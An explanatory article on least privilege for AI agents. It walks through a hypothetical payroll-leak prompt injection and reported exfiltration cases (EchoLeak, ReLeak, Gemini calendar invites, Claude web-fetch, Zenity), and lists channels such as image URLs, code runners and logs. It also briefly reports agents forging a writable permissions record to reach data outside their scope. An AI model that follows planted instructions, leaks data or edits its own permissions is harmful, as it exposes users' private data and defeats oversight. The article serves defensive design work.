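# Least Privilege for AI Agents: Keeping Private Data Apart from Communication Tools

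## How an agent that reads private data can be made to send it out

Least privilege for AI agents is the practice of giving each agent only the permissions that its task needs. It matters most for agents that can read private data, because a stranger who gets such an agent to read their text can sometimes make it send the data out. An agent that handles private data should therefore have no tool that could send the data to an outsider. Such a blunt rule is needed because of how agents take in text.

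### Agents, tools and a single stream of text

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools. A tool is ordinary software that the model operates by writing a request, for instance to search a mailbox, read a table or send a message. The software around the model runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then reads the whole input again and writes either another request or a final answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this loop with a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent has to run a search, make some retrievals and write to disk, although the user doesn't spell out any of these steps.

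The model works from a single text, called its context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the descriptions of the tools and whatever the tools return. The model handles all of it as a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) points out that nothing in this process separates data from instructions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting tools to models, doesn't separate them either. It delivers tool descriptions, documents and tool outputs into the same context, and *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) treats this design as the protocol's core flaw.

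Older software has also confused data with instructions. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, trace one family of software vulnerabilities to the fact that ordinary computers keep program code and data in the same memory, so that data can end up running as code. Operating systems now prevent this by marking regions of memory so that a program can write to a region or execute it, but not both. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solve this because the database engine never interprets the visitor's text as a command.

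*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) concludes that language models have no counterpart to these fixes, or at least none in wide use. Developers can lower the risk by training a model to rank its user's instructions above anything it finds in a document, and by marking outside text as data. David C describes both measures as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not contain one.

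A strict split between instructions and data might not be desirable. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents are useful partly because they pick up new instructions as they work. An agent has to follow a tool's manual to use the tool. An agent asked to summarise one software issue may find that it depends on a second and reasonably summarise both. An attack differs from these cases in who wrote the text that changed the agent's behaviour and how much the behaviour changed.

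Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions hidden in text that an outsider could have written or altered, as if its user had given them. Willison, who coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, distinguishes it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) from jailbreaking, where someone talks a model directly into producing something embarrassing. Prompt injection becomes a developer's problem as soon as their agent can reach private data, because the injected instructions can then cause exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it. Developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as the model vendor's problem.

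### A payroll assistant that leaks

Suppose a company runs a staff assistant built from three agents. An orchestrator agent takes requests from staff, divides each task among the other agents and combines their answers. A records agent reads a staff directory and a payroll table. The directory contains each person's team, manager, email address and a free-text note, and many people can edit it. Few people may see the payroll table. A mail agent sends email. Once a month, a payroll officer legitimately asks the assistant to email each manager their team's payroll total.

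The attacker is allowed to edit the directory but not to see the payroll table. They could be a colleague or a contractor, because "outsider" here means anyone without a right to the data. The leak takes five steps.

1. The attacker edits the note in a directory entry, adding text that a model could take for part of its task.
2. At the end of the month the payroll officer starts the usual job. The records agent reads the directory, including the altered entry, and then the payroll table. The attacker's text and everyone's salaries now sit in one context.
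3. The records agent follows the planted text. Its answer to the orchestrator contains the team totals and also a list of individual salaries with an extra recipient.
4. Nothing marks the extra item as foreign, so the orchestrator passes it to the mail agent with the rest.
5. The mail agent sends everything. The managers receive their totals as they do every month, and the attacker receives the salaries.

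Each agent used only permissions the company had given it. Nobody stole a password or exploited a bug in the ordinary sense, and the payroll officer saw a task that finished normally.

A flaw in Google's Gemini assistant, since fixed, let an outsider use a calendar invitation to extract details of a user's private meetings. *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the account of Miggo Security, the firm that found it. The outsider sent the target an invitation with instructions hidden in its description. When the target later asked Gemini about the day's meetings, Gemini summarised the private meetings and wrote the summary into a new calendar event, which the outsider could open in many company set-ups. Gemini gave the target a harmless reply, and the data got out without any email being sent.

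Separating the part that reads from the part that sends also failed in a test much like the payroll case. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes an agent with two add-on skills, one for reading a user's inbox and one for sending email. An attacker's message in the inbox was enough to make the agent pass the contents of other emails from the first skill to the second, which sent them to the attacker. Neither skill was malicious. The user had loosely asked the agent to handle whatever the inbox needed, and the agent took this as permission to send the emails.

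*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three related methods, together named ReLeak, for stealing data through Microsoft's assistant without the victim clicking anything.

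### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argued that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They reasoned that a program with few privileges does less damage when something goes wrong, and that when someone misuses a privilege, auditors have fewer programs to examine. The payroll officer needs the records agent to be under what their glossary calls *confinement*, which means that a borrowed program can read data but cannot release it.

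Together, the two agents in the payroll assistant can do more than the task needs, even though the records agent cannot send anything and the mail agent cannot open the payroll table. The task only requires sending team totals to managers, but the records agent can pass any salary to the mail agent, which can email any address.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a program with legitimate authority ended up using it for the wrong party. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whether each write should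 use the user's authority or its own.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold its own token for the statistics file and would write debugging output only through a token that the user supplied. A user without a token for the billing file could then not make the compiler overwrite it. This works because the compiler's code determines in advance which token to use for each output.

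The first difficulty with agents is identifying whose authority is missing. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy with a set $R$ of permitted pairs of subject and resource. The deputy is confused when it uses a resource for which $(\text{user}, \text{resource}) \notin R$ but $(\text{agent}, \text{resource}) \in R$. The paper's example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries and gets them from an agent with administrative access. Checking the user's rights would stop that request but not the payroll leak, because the payroll officer who started the task is entitled to the table. The person without rights is whoever wrote the directory note, and the system has no record of that person giving an order. More generally, according to *Silent Egress* (2026), the classical deputy is unclear about whom it serves, while with an agent it is unclear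 what the person it serves intended.

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, explain why the classical remedy then fails. They call a deputy stochastic when it

- holds authority over more resources than the request in front of it needs, and chooses which to use;
- makes that choice by a process that can give different results for identical inputs, with no proof tying the choice to what the requester may have;
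- receives instructions and data over a single channel, so that anyone who can place text there competes with the legitimate user.

Capabilities and checks on whose authority is being used both assume that the deputy, here an AI agent, can reliably tell instructions from data. In the payroll leak, the tokens for the payroll table and the mail server would all be genuine, and the planted note would only influence which ones the agents use and for what. A token that only allowed mail to the managers would help a great deal, but it would do so by reducing the agents' authority. Baig and colleagues also conclude that a security argument cannot rely on the deputy behaving correctly, so the designer has to put the authority out of its reach.

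An access check can work as designed and still let an agent take data its task doesn't call for. One experiment ran 373 trials across eight model configurations on a service that holds data for many customers, or tenants. In one group of trials, the agent named the tenant whose data it wanted, and the service checked that the agent's credential covered that tenant. Agents given a plausible pretext asked for data outside the task in 26 of 41 trials, and the service returned it every time because the check passed. With the tenant's name removed from the request format, agents could not make such a request. In 12 of 56 trials, however, they got access outside their scope by forging the record that defined it, which the setup had left writable. Removing the name therefore works only if the agent cannot edit its own permissions.

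### How far better models help

The best argument against restricting agents is that models have become much harder to fool. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces July 2026 results from a benchmark of indirect injection, where the attack arrives in outside content. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor. In browser tests, attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Anthropic has since called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on the external benchmark.

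The gains are uneven, though. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company in the July results, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 failed rarely when the attack came directly through chat and more often when it came through tools and external content, as it does in the payroll case.

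Repeated attempts raise the risk. Opus 5's 2.0% over 15 attempts is ten times its rate for a single attempt, and an attacker with edit rights to a directory can try again every month. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out a leak, because passing *n* trials "bounds a rate and not a possibility", as Baig and colleagues put it. If each of the 129 browser scenarios counts as one independent trial, zero successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The real uncertainty is larger, because an attacker chooses new attacks instead of drawing them at random from the test set. A low rate may be good enough for an agent that sorts newsletters, but it probably isn't for one that handles salaries, especially where a change of permissions could make the same leak impossible.

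### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison published a rule of thumb for deciding which permission to change. He named three abilities that are dangerous in combination, the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send data out. An agent with all three is open to the attack. The Agents Rule of Two, a later design rule, builds on a similar set of three. In the payroll assistant, no single agent has all three abilities, but the system as a whole does. The records agent has access to private data and is exposed to untrusted content, the mail agent can communicate externally, and the orchestrator passes text freely between them.

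The attack needs every part at once, and if any part is missing, no data reaches the adversary. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) expresses the requirement for a related threat, a model with malicious behaviour trained into it, as the conjunction $S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R$. The terms are access to a secret ($S$), a trigger that sets off the behaviour ($T$), authority to act ($A$), a permitted way to send data out ($E$) and an adversary able to receive the result ($R$). In the payroll case, the directory note serves as the trigger.

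Suppose an ordinary program adds up the salaries and gives the records agent only the team totals. The planted note may still cause a stray email, but no individual salary has entered any model's context, so the attacker can get at most the totals.

Removing the untrusted content works as well. If the managers' names and addresses come from a list that only the payroll office can edit, and the records agent never opens the directory, the attacker has nowhere to write instructions for it. David C passes on a short version of this idea, which is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that had just read a contractor's note could then do only what the contractor could, which would not include opening the payroll table. But almost any field someone can type into counts as untrusted content, and a company can easily overlook one.

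If the agents lose external communication, the records agent can still read both sources. It writes its answer to a place that only the payroll office can open, and no agent has a tool that reaches anyone else. The planted note can still corrupt the answer, so a manager's total may be wrong, but the salaries stay inside. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft between 2023 and 2025, and reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually in this way, by closing the route through which the data left. For an assistant whose purpose is to work with private records, external communication is often the easiest of the three abilities to give up. But the payroll task ends with an email to each manager, so simply deleting the mail agent would stop the monthly job as well as the leak.

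## Listing what an agent can read and every way it can send data out

Before the company changes any of the payroll assistant's permissions, it has to know which ones can move data out. Email is an obvious route, but several well-documented leaks of 2025 and 2026 went through things that hardly anyone would call a communication tool, such as an image in a chatbot's answer or a document saved to a company drive. Restricting only the tools with "send" in their names would have left these routes open.

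### Four entries for each tool

For every tool that any of the agents can use, the designer records:

1. what the tool reads;
2. who could have written or altered that text;
3. where the tool writes, including anything it sends out in order to do its reading;
4. who can see the result.

If the second entry includes an outsider, the text is untrusted input. The last two entries identify sinks, the places an agent can send or write data to. A sink is observable if someone not entitled to the data can read it. Any tool that can write to an observable sink is a communication tool, whatever its name.

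Designers should build the inventory from the running system, because its documentation may be out of date. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports on thousands of agents that the firm Arrakis Security examined in its customers' systems. Some had connections to services outside their listed integrations. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but kept their credentials. The figures may differ at other companies, but an inventory limited to agents in daily use would have missed most of the enabled agents in these systems.

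So far the payroll assistant has had two reading tools and one sending tool. Suppose its configuration includes more than these. The records agent can also look up tax rates on the web and run short programs to add up salaries. The payroll officer reads answers in a window that displays images, and an outside IT contractor maintains a log of everything the agents do.

| Tool | What it reads | Who could have written that | Where it writes | Who can see the result |
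|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directory lookup (records agent) | Names, teams, managers, addresses, notes | Anyone with edit rights, contractors included | The agent's context | Nobody outside the assistant |
| Payroll query (records agent) | Every salary | The payroll office | The agent's context | Nobody outside the assistant |
| Web lookup (records agent) | Public pages | Anyone | The web address it requests | Whoever runs the site |
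| Program runner (records agent) | Payroll rows, files in its folder | The model, steered by any text it has read | Files, and any network address it can reach | Whoever runs the machine at that address |
| Send email (mail agent) | The orchestrator's draft | Anyone whose text reached the orchestrator | Any mailbox | The recipient |
| Answer window (orchestrator) | The orchestrator's answer | Anyone whose text reached the orchestrator | The officer's screen, and the address of any image it loads | The payroll officer, and whoever runs the image's server |
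| Activity log (all agents) | Every tool request and result | Anyone whose text reached any agent | The log store | The IT contractor |

The table includes the answer window and the log because software copies the agents' output into them, even though the model doesn't call them as tools. Five of the seven rows list a recipient who may have no right to see the salaries, so the assistant has five communication tools, not the one its designers counted. The records agent also has all three abilities of the lethal trifecta by itself. It could send the salaries out through the web lookup or the program runner, bypassing the orchestrator and the mail agent.

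The "who could have written that" column is easy to get wrong because outsiders' text often appears under an internal name. Companies that use Zendesk for customer support often connect it to Jira, their internal task tracker, so a stranger's email automatically becomes an internal ticket. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration by Zenity Labs in which a coding assistant read such a ticket and sent a secret token from the company's code to an outside website. The column should name the person who first wrote the text, even if other systems have since copied it.

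The last column determines whether private data that an agent uses becomes a leak. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines $U_j$ as the private items that a system uses during attack $j$, and $V_j$ as the items that the attacker can recover from what they can see. If a records agent loads the entire payroll table but no outsider sees any of its output, $U_j$ is large and $V_j$ is empty. In the paper's tests, attackers recovered agents' stored memories almost completely. Systems that look up documents leaked often but usually only in part, and leaks through tools depended heavily on which outputs were visible. Those outputs include the arguments in a tool request and the results that a tool echoes back, both of which end up in the payroll assistant's log.

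### Why a tool's name is a poor guide

A tool that fetches web pages can also send data out, because a web address can carry almost any text after the site's name, and the site's server receives the whole address with each request. Search queries are outgoing text too. If a query contains an employee's name and salary, that data has left the company as soon as an outside search service receives it.

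To prevent the simplest leak, Anthropic designed the web-fetching tool for its Claude models so that it can't open an address the model has made up. But in July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used the tool to get a user's name, home city and employer out of Claude, because it could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Anthropic then removed that ability.

Data can also leave through images and links, which Microsoft (2025) lists among the demonstrated ways of getting data out of systems built on language models. When a chat window displays an image, the reader's browser requests it from the image's address, and the server there receives any data in that address without the reader clicking anything. A link leaks data in the same way once the reader clicks it. Microsoft blocked both routes with ordinary software, so the protection doesn't depend on the model detecting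 the attack.

An agent can leak data even by emailing its own user. Agents in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's inbox without approval. Willison described in May 2026 how these messages could contain images from outside sites. When the user opened a message, the image request could send an attacker links for downloading the user's files. A table that lists only the recipient would not show this risk.

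A tool that runs programs can open network connections unless something blocks them, so its row has to include every address the machine can reach. A tool that only writes files may give an agent the same access. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* warns that an agent that can write to certain system or configuration files can get code to run when another program later executes them.

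Other tools send data out by leaving text where people can find it later. In the Gemini case, the agent put the private summary in a calendar event that the outsider could open. Anyone can read a comment on a public code project. A customer may see every reply on a support ticket, including those staff meant only for each other. Memory and files that other agents read also need rows, even if no person opens them.

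Each call to a hosted model sends the whole context to the company that hosts it, which is easy to forget. A contract may allow that company to receive payroll data, but someone has to check. Help Net Security also mentions agents that pass content to another company's model and let its answer decide their next step. Secrets can also enter a context by accident. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a settings file during a routine code review. It instead collected all of the computer's environment variables, which store settings for programs, and leaked live passwords.

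### Leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how an outsider could use Copilot to steal company data by sending one email.

The employee didn't have to open the email. When they later asked Copilot about something else, its search could return the email along with internal material. Copilot's answer then included an image whose address contained internal data, and the employee's browser requested the image automatically. A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch another address on request, and it passed the data to the outsider's server. The attack could send out anything in Copilot's context, including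 the chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved.

Aim Labs found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's disclosure said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks and customers did not need to do anything. According to Ravia, customers also could not have prevented the leak, since no administrator setting would have stopped it.

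The fix closed one route. In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another, through Copilot's enterprise search, which needed a single click and exposed emails, meeting details, private files and the codes people use to log in. Microsoft's *CVE 2026 42824* lists that flaw as fully mitigated. Then, on 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, by now part of Cato Networks, published the three ReLeak methods in Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the routes and the dates of Microsoft's patches:

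- Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fetched the image and so forwarded the data to an outside server. Microsoft patched this on 15 November.
- Copilot created a document containing an address with data in it, and Microsoft's background software opened the address while processing the file. Microsoft patched this on 11 November.
- Copilot's code interpreter, an isolated environment for running programs, sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft patched this on 17 September.

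Cato knew of no customers who had lost data through any of them.

The EchoLeak and ReLeak attacks did not rely on Copilot messaging an outsider, so a list of its messaging tools would have shown nothing wrong. Fadilpašić explains that the Bing route worked because the rule about where images may come from applies only to the browser, and another Microsoft service made the request. The inventory therefore needs to include all software that makes requests as a result of what the agent writes, even if it runs after the user has left. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that the document route could send data out after the chat had ended.

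According to Punto Informatico, Microsoft's documentation stated that the code interpreter blocked outgoing traffic. The documentation was wrong, so a reviewer should attempt a connection from inside the environment before writing "none" in the "where it writes" column.

### Denying outbound connections by default

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, tested a range of agents over six months, from coding tools to assistants that run all the time. The agents it could exploit typically had the same four faults:

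- people who had no business using an agent could reach it;
- the agent's tools could run arbitrary programs;
- nothing limited the agent's outgoing network connections;
- passwords and access tokens lay in plain text where the agent could read them.

Without a network limit, an overlooked tool can leak data. NVIDIA recommends a default-deny rule, under which software outside the agent blocks every outgoing connection except those to a short list of destinations the agent's tasks require. The agent cannot edit this list. The payroll assistant's program runner needs no network connection to add up salaries, so its list would be empty. The mail agent needs the company's mail server. The web lookup needs at most the tax authority's site, and it could be removed if an ordinary program copied the rates into a table each month.

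This approach doesn't require anyone to predict how data might get out. A blocked connection fails whether it comes from an image, a program or a tool that the inventory missed. The testers found that tight limits forced them to work through the agent instead of connecting directly to the machine it ran on, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

An approved address can still let data reach an attacker, though, and approving a large service allows data to reach anyone who uses it. Willison has collected several cases. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's developer API, where an attacker with an account could receive the victim's files. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, so an attacker's form could collect the contents of private emails. Superhuman issued a fix. Salesforce had approved a domain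 whose registration had since expired, and researchers registered it themselves. Salesforce corrected its list and stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted addresses. Before adding an address, designers should therefore check who can receive data there as well as who owns it.

The traffic records from such a rule also help check the inventory. *Silent Egress* judged leaks by observed network traffic, because an agent's answer can look normal while a tool call sends data out. If an address appears in the payroll assistant's traffic but not in its table, the table is missing a row.

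An agent can also disclose data through its chat replies, which network rules don't cover. Even where NVIDIA's testers could not send credentials out over the network, they could often get the agent to reveal them in conversation. Several of the agents they tested held individual people's credentials and would answer any authorised user of the internal network. If the payroll assistant answers anyone on the staff, its replies can reveal every salary to any employee. The company has to restrict who can ask the assistant questions as well as where the software can connect.

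### Which channels a designer can close

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a service program and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass it to its owner. He pointed out that a program which does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong results, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. He sorted the ways out into three kinds:

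- *Storage channels* are places where the program can write and someone else can read, at once or later. The payroll assistant's log and directory notes are examples.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example was the bill for the service, which its owner has to see. For the payroll assistant it is the monthly email.
- *Covert channels* were never meant to carry information. A program can, for instance, vary how hard it works the computer, and another program can measure the effect.

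To confine a program, the designer has to list every channel through which it could leak data and block each one. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Some are well hidden. For example, on a computer that locks a file while someone is reading it, one program can signal another by opening the file, because the other can detect the lock.

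Storage channels are fairly easy to block once the designer has found them. In the payroll assistant, the company can keep salaries out of the log or stop the contractor from reading it, make the directory read-only for the agents, and turn off outside images in the answer window. The program runner can still add up salaries without a network connection and with its files deleted after each job.

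A legitimate channel has to stay open, so the designer controls what goes through it. Lampson's masking rule requires the caller to determine everything the confined program puts into the channel. He estimated that restricting the form of a bill could cut the information it carries to a few bits or tens of bits. In the payroll example, a model that writes the email freely can include the whole salary list. If it fills in only a seven-digit total in a fixed template, it can convey at most $\log_2 10^7 \approx 23$ bits per message, which is still enough to reveal one person's salary. If an ordinary program supplies both the total and the manager's address, the model chooses nothing, so the email carries only what the payroll officer intended.

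Covert channels are much harder to close. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's ordinary-looking actions on the web can also reveal private data, and that checks on the content it sends do not detect this. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 comment on Lampson's paper concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones would reduce performance unreasonably. Lampson's fallback was to limit how much a covert channel can carry, and *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) takes up his problem for AI agents that learn their behaviour. For the payroll assistant, the simplest such limit is to give the records agent no web access, since a website can't observe an agent that never contacts it.

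Lampson also added a transitivity rule. If a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. In the payroll assistant, the company therefore has to confine the orchestrator and the mail agent as well as the records agent.

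## Deciding which agents should lose their communication tools

The payroll assistant's five communication tools are spread across all three agents, so the company has to decide which tools to remove from each agent. Meta published a rule for this in October 2025.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a limit for each session, meaning a run of an agent that begins with an empty context. Until researchers can make models reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

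- [A] it can process untrusted input;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a booking or a database record. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check.

Meta's main example is an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message could make it collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. Meta describes three ways to prevent this:

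- As [BC], Email-Bot processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, so the attacker's text never enters its context.
- As [AC], it has no access to sensitive data or systems, for instance because it runs in a test environment. The attack may work, but there is nothing worth stealing.
- As [AB], it reads everything, but it can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

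Only the last version, [AB], is much use for managing an inbox. The first ignores most of the mail that people want summarised, and the second has no real inbox to manage. The [AB] version also shows that an agent can satisfy the rule and still send some email. A mailbox that only entitled people can read is not an observable sink, so Email-Bot only has to lose the ability to send to other destinations.

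One of Meta's three other hypothetical agents is a travel assistant that searches the web and uses a customer's personal details to make bookings, so it has [A] and [B]. Meta restricts [C] by having the customer confirm every booking or payment, and by letting the agent open only web addresses that trusted sources return, never ones it has constructed. In notes on the *Agents Rule of Two*, a critic praises this approach of narrowing what a tool accepts instead of removing the tool. However, the approach depends heavily on which sources are trusted, as the leak through Claude's web-fetching tool showed.

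A research assistant that fills in web forms and contacts arbitrary sites has to process untrusted input [A] and communicate externally [C], so Meta limits its access to private data. The browser runs in isolation with no saved logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the user's request. The developer also tells the user how the agent might share their data, because the agent can still send out anything the user types into the request.

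The last example is a coding agent that runs programs across a company's internal systems with few interruptions. It needs [B] and [C], so Meta filters everything the agent reads by author, and people review the cases where the filter blocks something harmless. The critic doubts that this would work for code, since most code changes carry no cryptographic signature to prove who wrote them.

Coding agents that accept strangers' text have leaked secrets. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on three vendors' own code repositories, using the agents' default set-ups. Anthropic's agent leaked secrets. The company patched each flaw Meged reported, but Meged kept finding another way to extract them. The last method needed no connection to an attacker's server.

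### Switching in mid-session

An agent can also move from one permitted pair to another during a session, as long as the change breaks the path from untrusted input through private data to the outside. In Meta's example, an agent starts as [AC], browsing the internet without access to internal systems. When it opens those systems, it permanently loses its ability to communicate.

The records agent could look up the tax rates first, then lose its web lookup and network access, and only then open the payroll table. Instructions from a malicious web page might still be in its context and could corrupt the totals, but the agent could not send a salary out over the web. It would also have to lose write access to the contractor's log at the same time, because the log is another observable sink.

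The switch works in only one direction. If the agent regained web access after reading the payroll table, its context would contain both the attacker's text and the salaries while it had a way to send data out. Restoring the tool safely requires a new session that carries over nothing from the old one.

### Objections to the rule

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because it covers more than the lethal trifecta, which concerns only data theft. He soon objected, however, that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and state change as "safe", when it can do harm without any private data. Suppose a separate agent reads tax rates on the web and writes them into the table that payroll uses. Even though it never sees a salary, a planted instruction could make it enter a false rate, and everyone's pay would be wrong.

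One of the rule's authors accepted the objection, and Meta changed the diagram to read "lower risk". The author explained that the rule is a minimum for preventing the worst results of prompt injection, and that [B] covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. By that definition the tax-rate agent has all three properties, because the rates table is a sensitive system. This answers the objection but makes [B] harder to judge, since the designer has to know which systems would cause damage if an outsider changed them. A designer concerned with leaks therefore still has to check both where the agent can send data and what a stranger could make it alter.

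The critic also asks how to separate spam, which is untrusted, from private mail when both arrive in one inbox. Trusting certain senders, as Email-Bot does, doesn't solve this, because a friend can forward a stranger's message and an attacker can take over a friend's account. It is safer to treat the whole inbox as both untrusted and private. The agent then has [A] and [B] whichever message it reads, so communication is the property to restrict. The same applies to a customer database that takes entries from a public web form.

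The critic also asks whether [C] includes changes to the agent's own memory, and guesses that it doesn't. The answer matters because the rule applies per session, and an agent that reads notes it saved in an earlier session doesn't start from an empty context. A practitioner at the security company Sophos, writing in SC Media, compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads in every session, and advises companies to log memory writes as security events. A cautious designer would count saved notes as [C] when the agent writes them and as [A] when it reads them back. If the notes contain salaries, they also count as [B].

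Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. It acknowledges that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers, and that a user may confirm a harmful action without reading it. Meta also expects trouble with background tasks, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective, and it is researching whether other AI agents could do the checking. Those agents would also read text, so an attacker could try to mislead them too.

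### Can a resistant model be exempt?

Meta intends its rule to apply only until models can reliably refuse prompt injection. A company using one of the best current models might argue that its model already can, and leave its payroll agents as they are.

That argument would have failed a year ago. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. According to Willison, attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and a contest with 500 human participants defeated all 12. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and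 63% within 100.

The best models are now far more resistant to injection attacks. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of independent test results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it includes.

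On the same tracker, attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both have open weights, which makes them attractive to a company that wants to keep payroll data on its own machines. Cheaper versions of a resistant model can also be easier to attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than larger Claude models on Gray Swan's benchmark, mainly when it operated a computer through the screen. An exemption would therefore have to end whenever someone changed the model.

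An agent's vulnerability to attack depends as much on its setting as on its model. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time. In Anthropic's browser tests without added safeguards, attacks on the same model succeeded 29.7% of the time. Opus 4.8 had a similar gap, with a success rate of 31.5% in the browser and, according to VentureBeat, 7.03% for single attempts in a coding environment without safeguards. More capable models aren't always safer, since browser attacks succeeded less often against Sonnet 5 than against Mythos 5 or Opus 5.

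Opus 5's perfect score in 129 browser scenarios also depended on two extra layers of software. According to The Decoder, one scanned incoming text for hidden instructions and the other blocked dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. A company that calls the model through its own software may not have those layers, so it would need to test its own set-up before relying on the published figure.

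Even 2.3% is a high success rate for attacks on a payroll system. At that rate, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 100 companies would expect to succeed at about two of them. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, a post about protecting Google's own office software, that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

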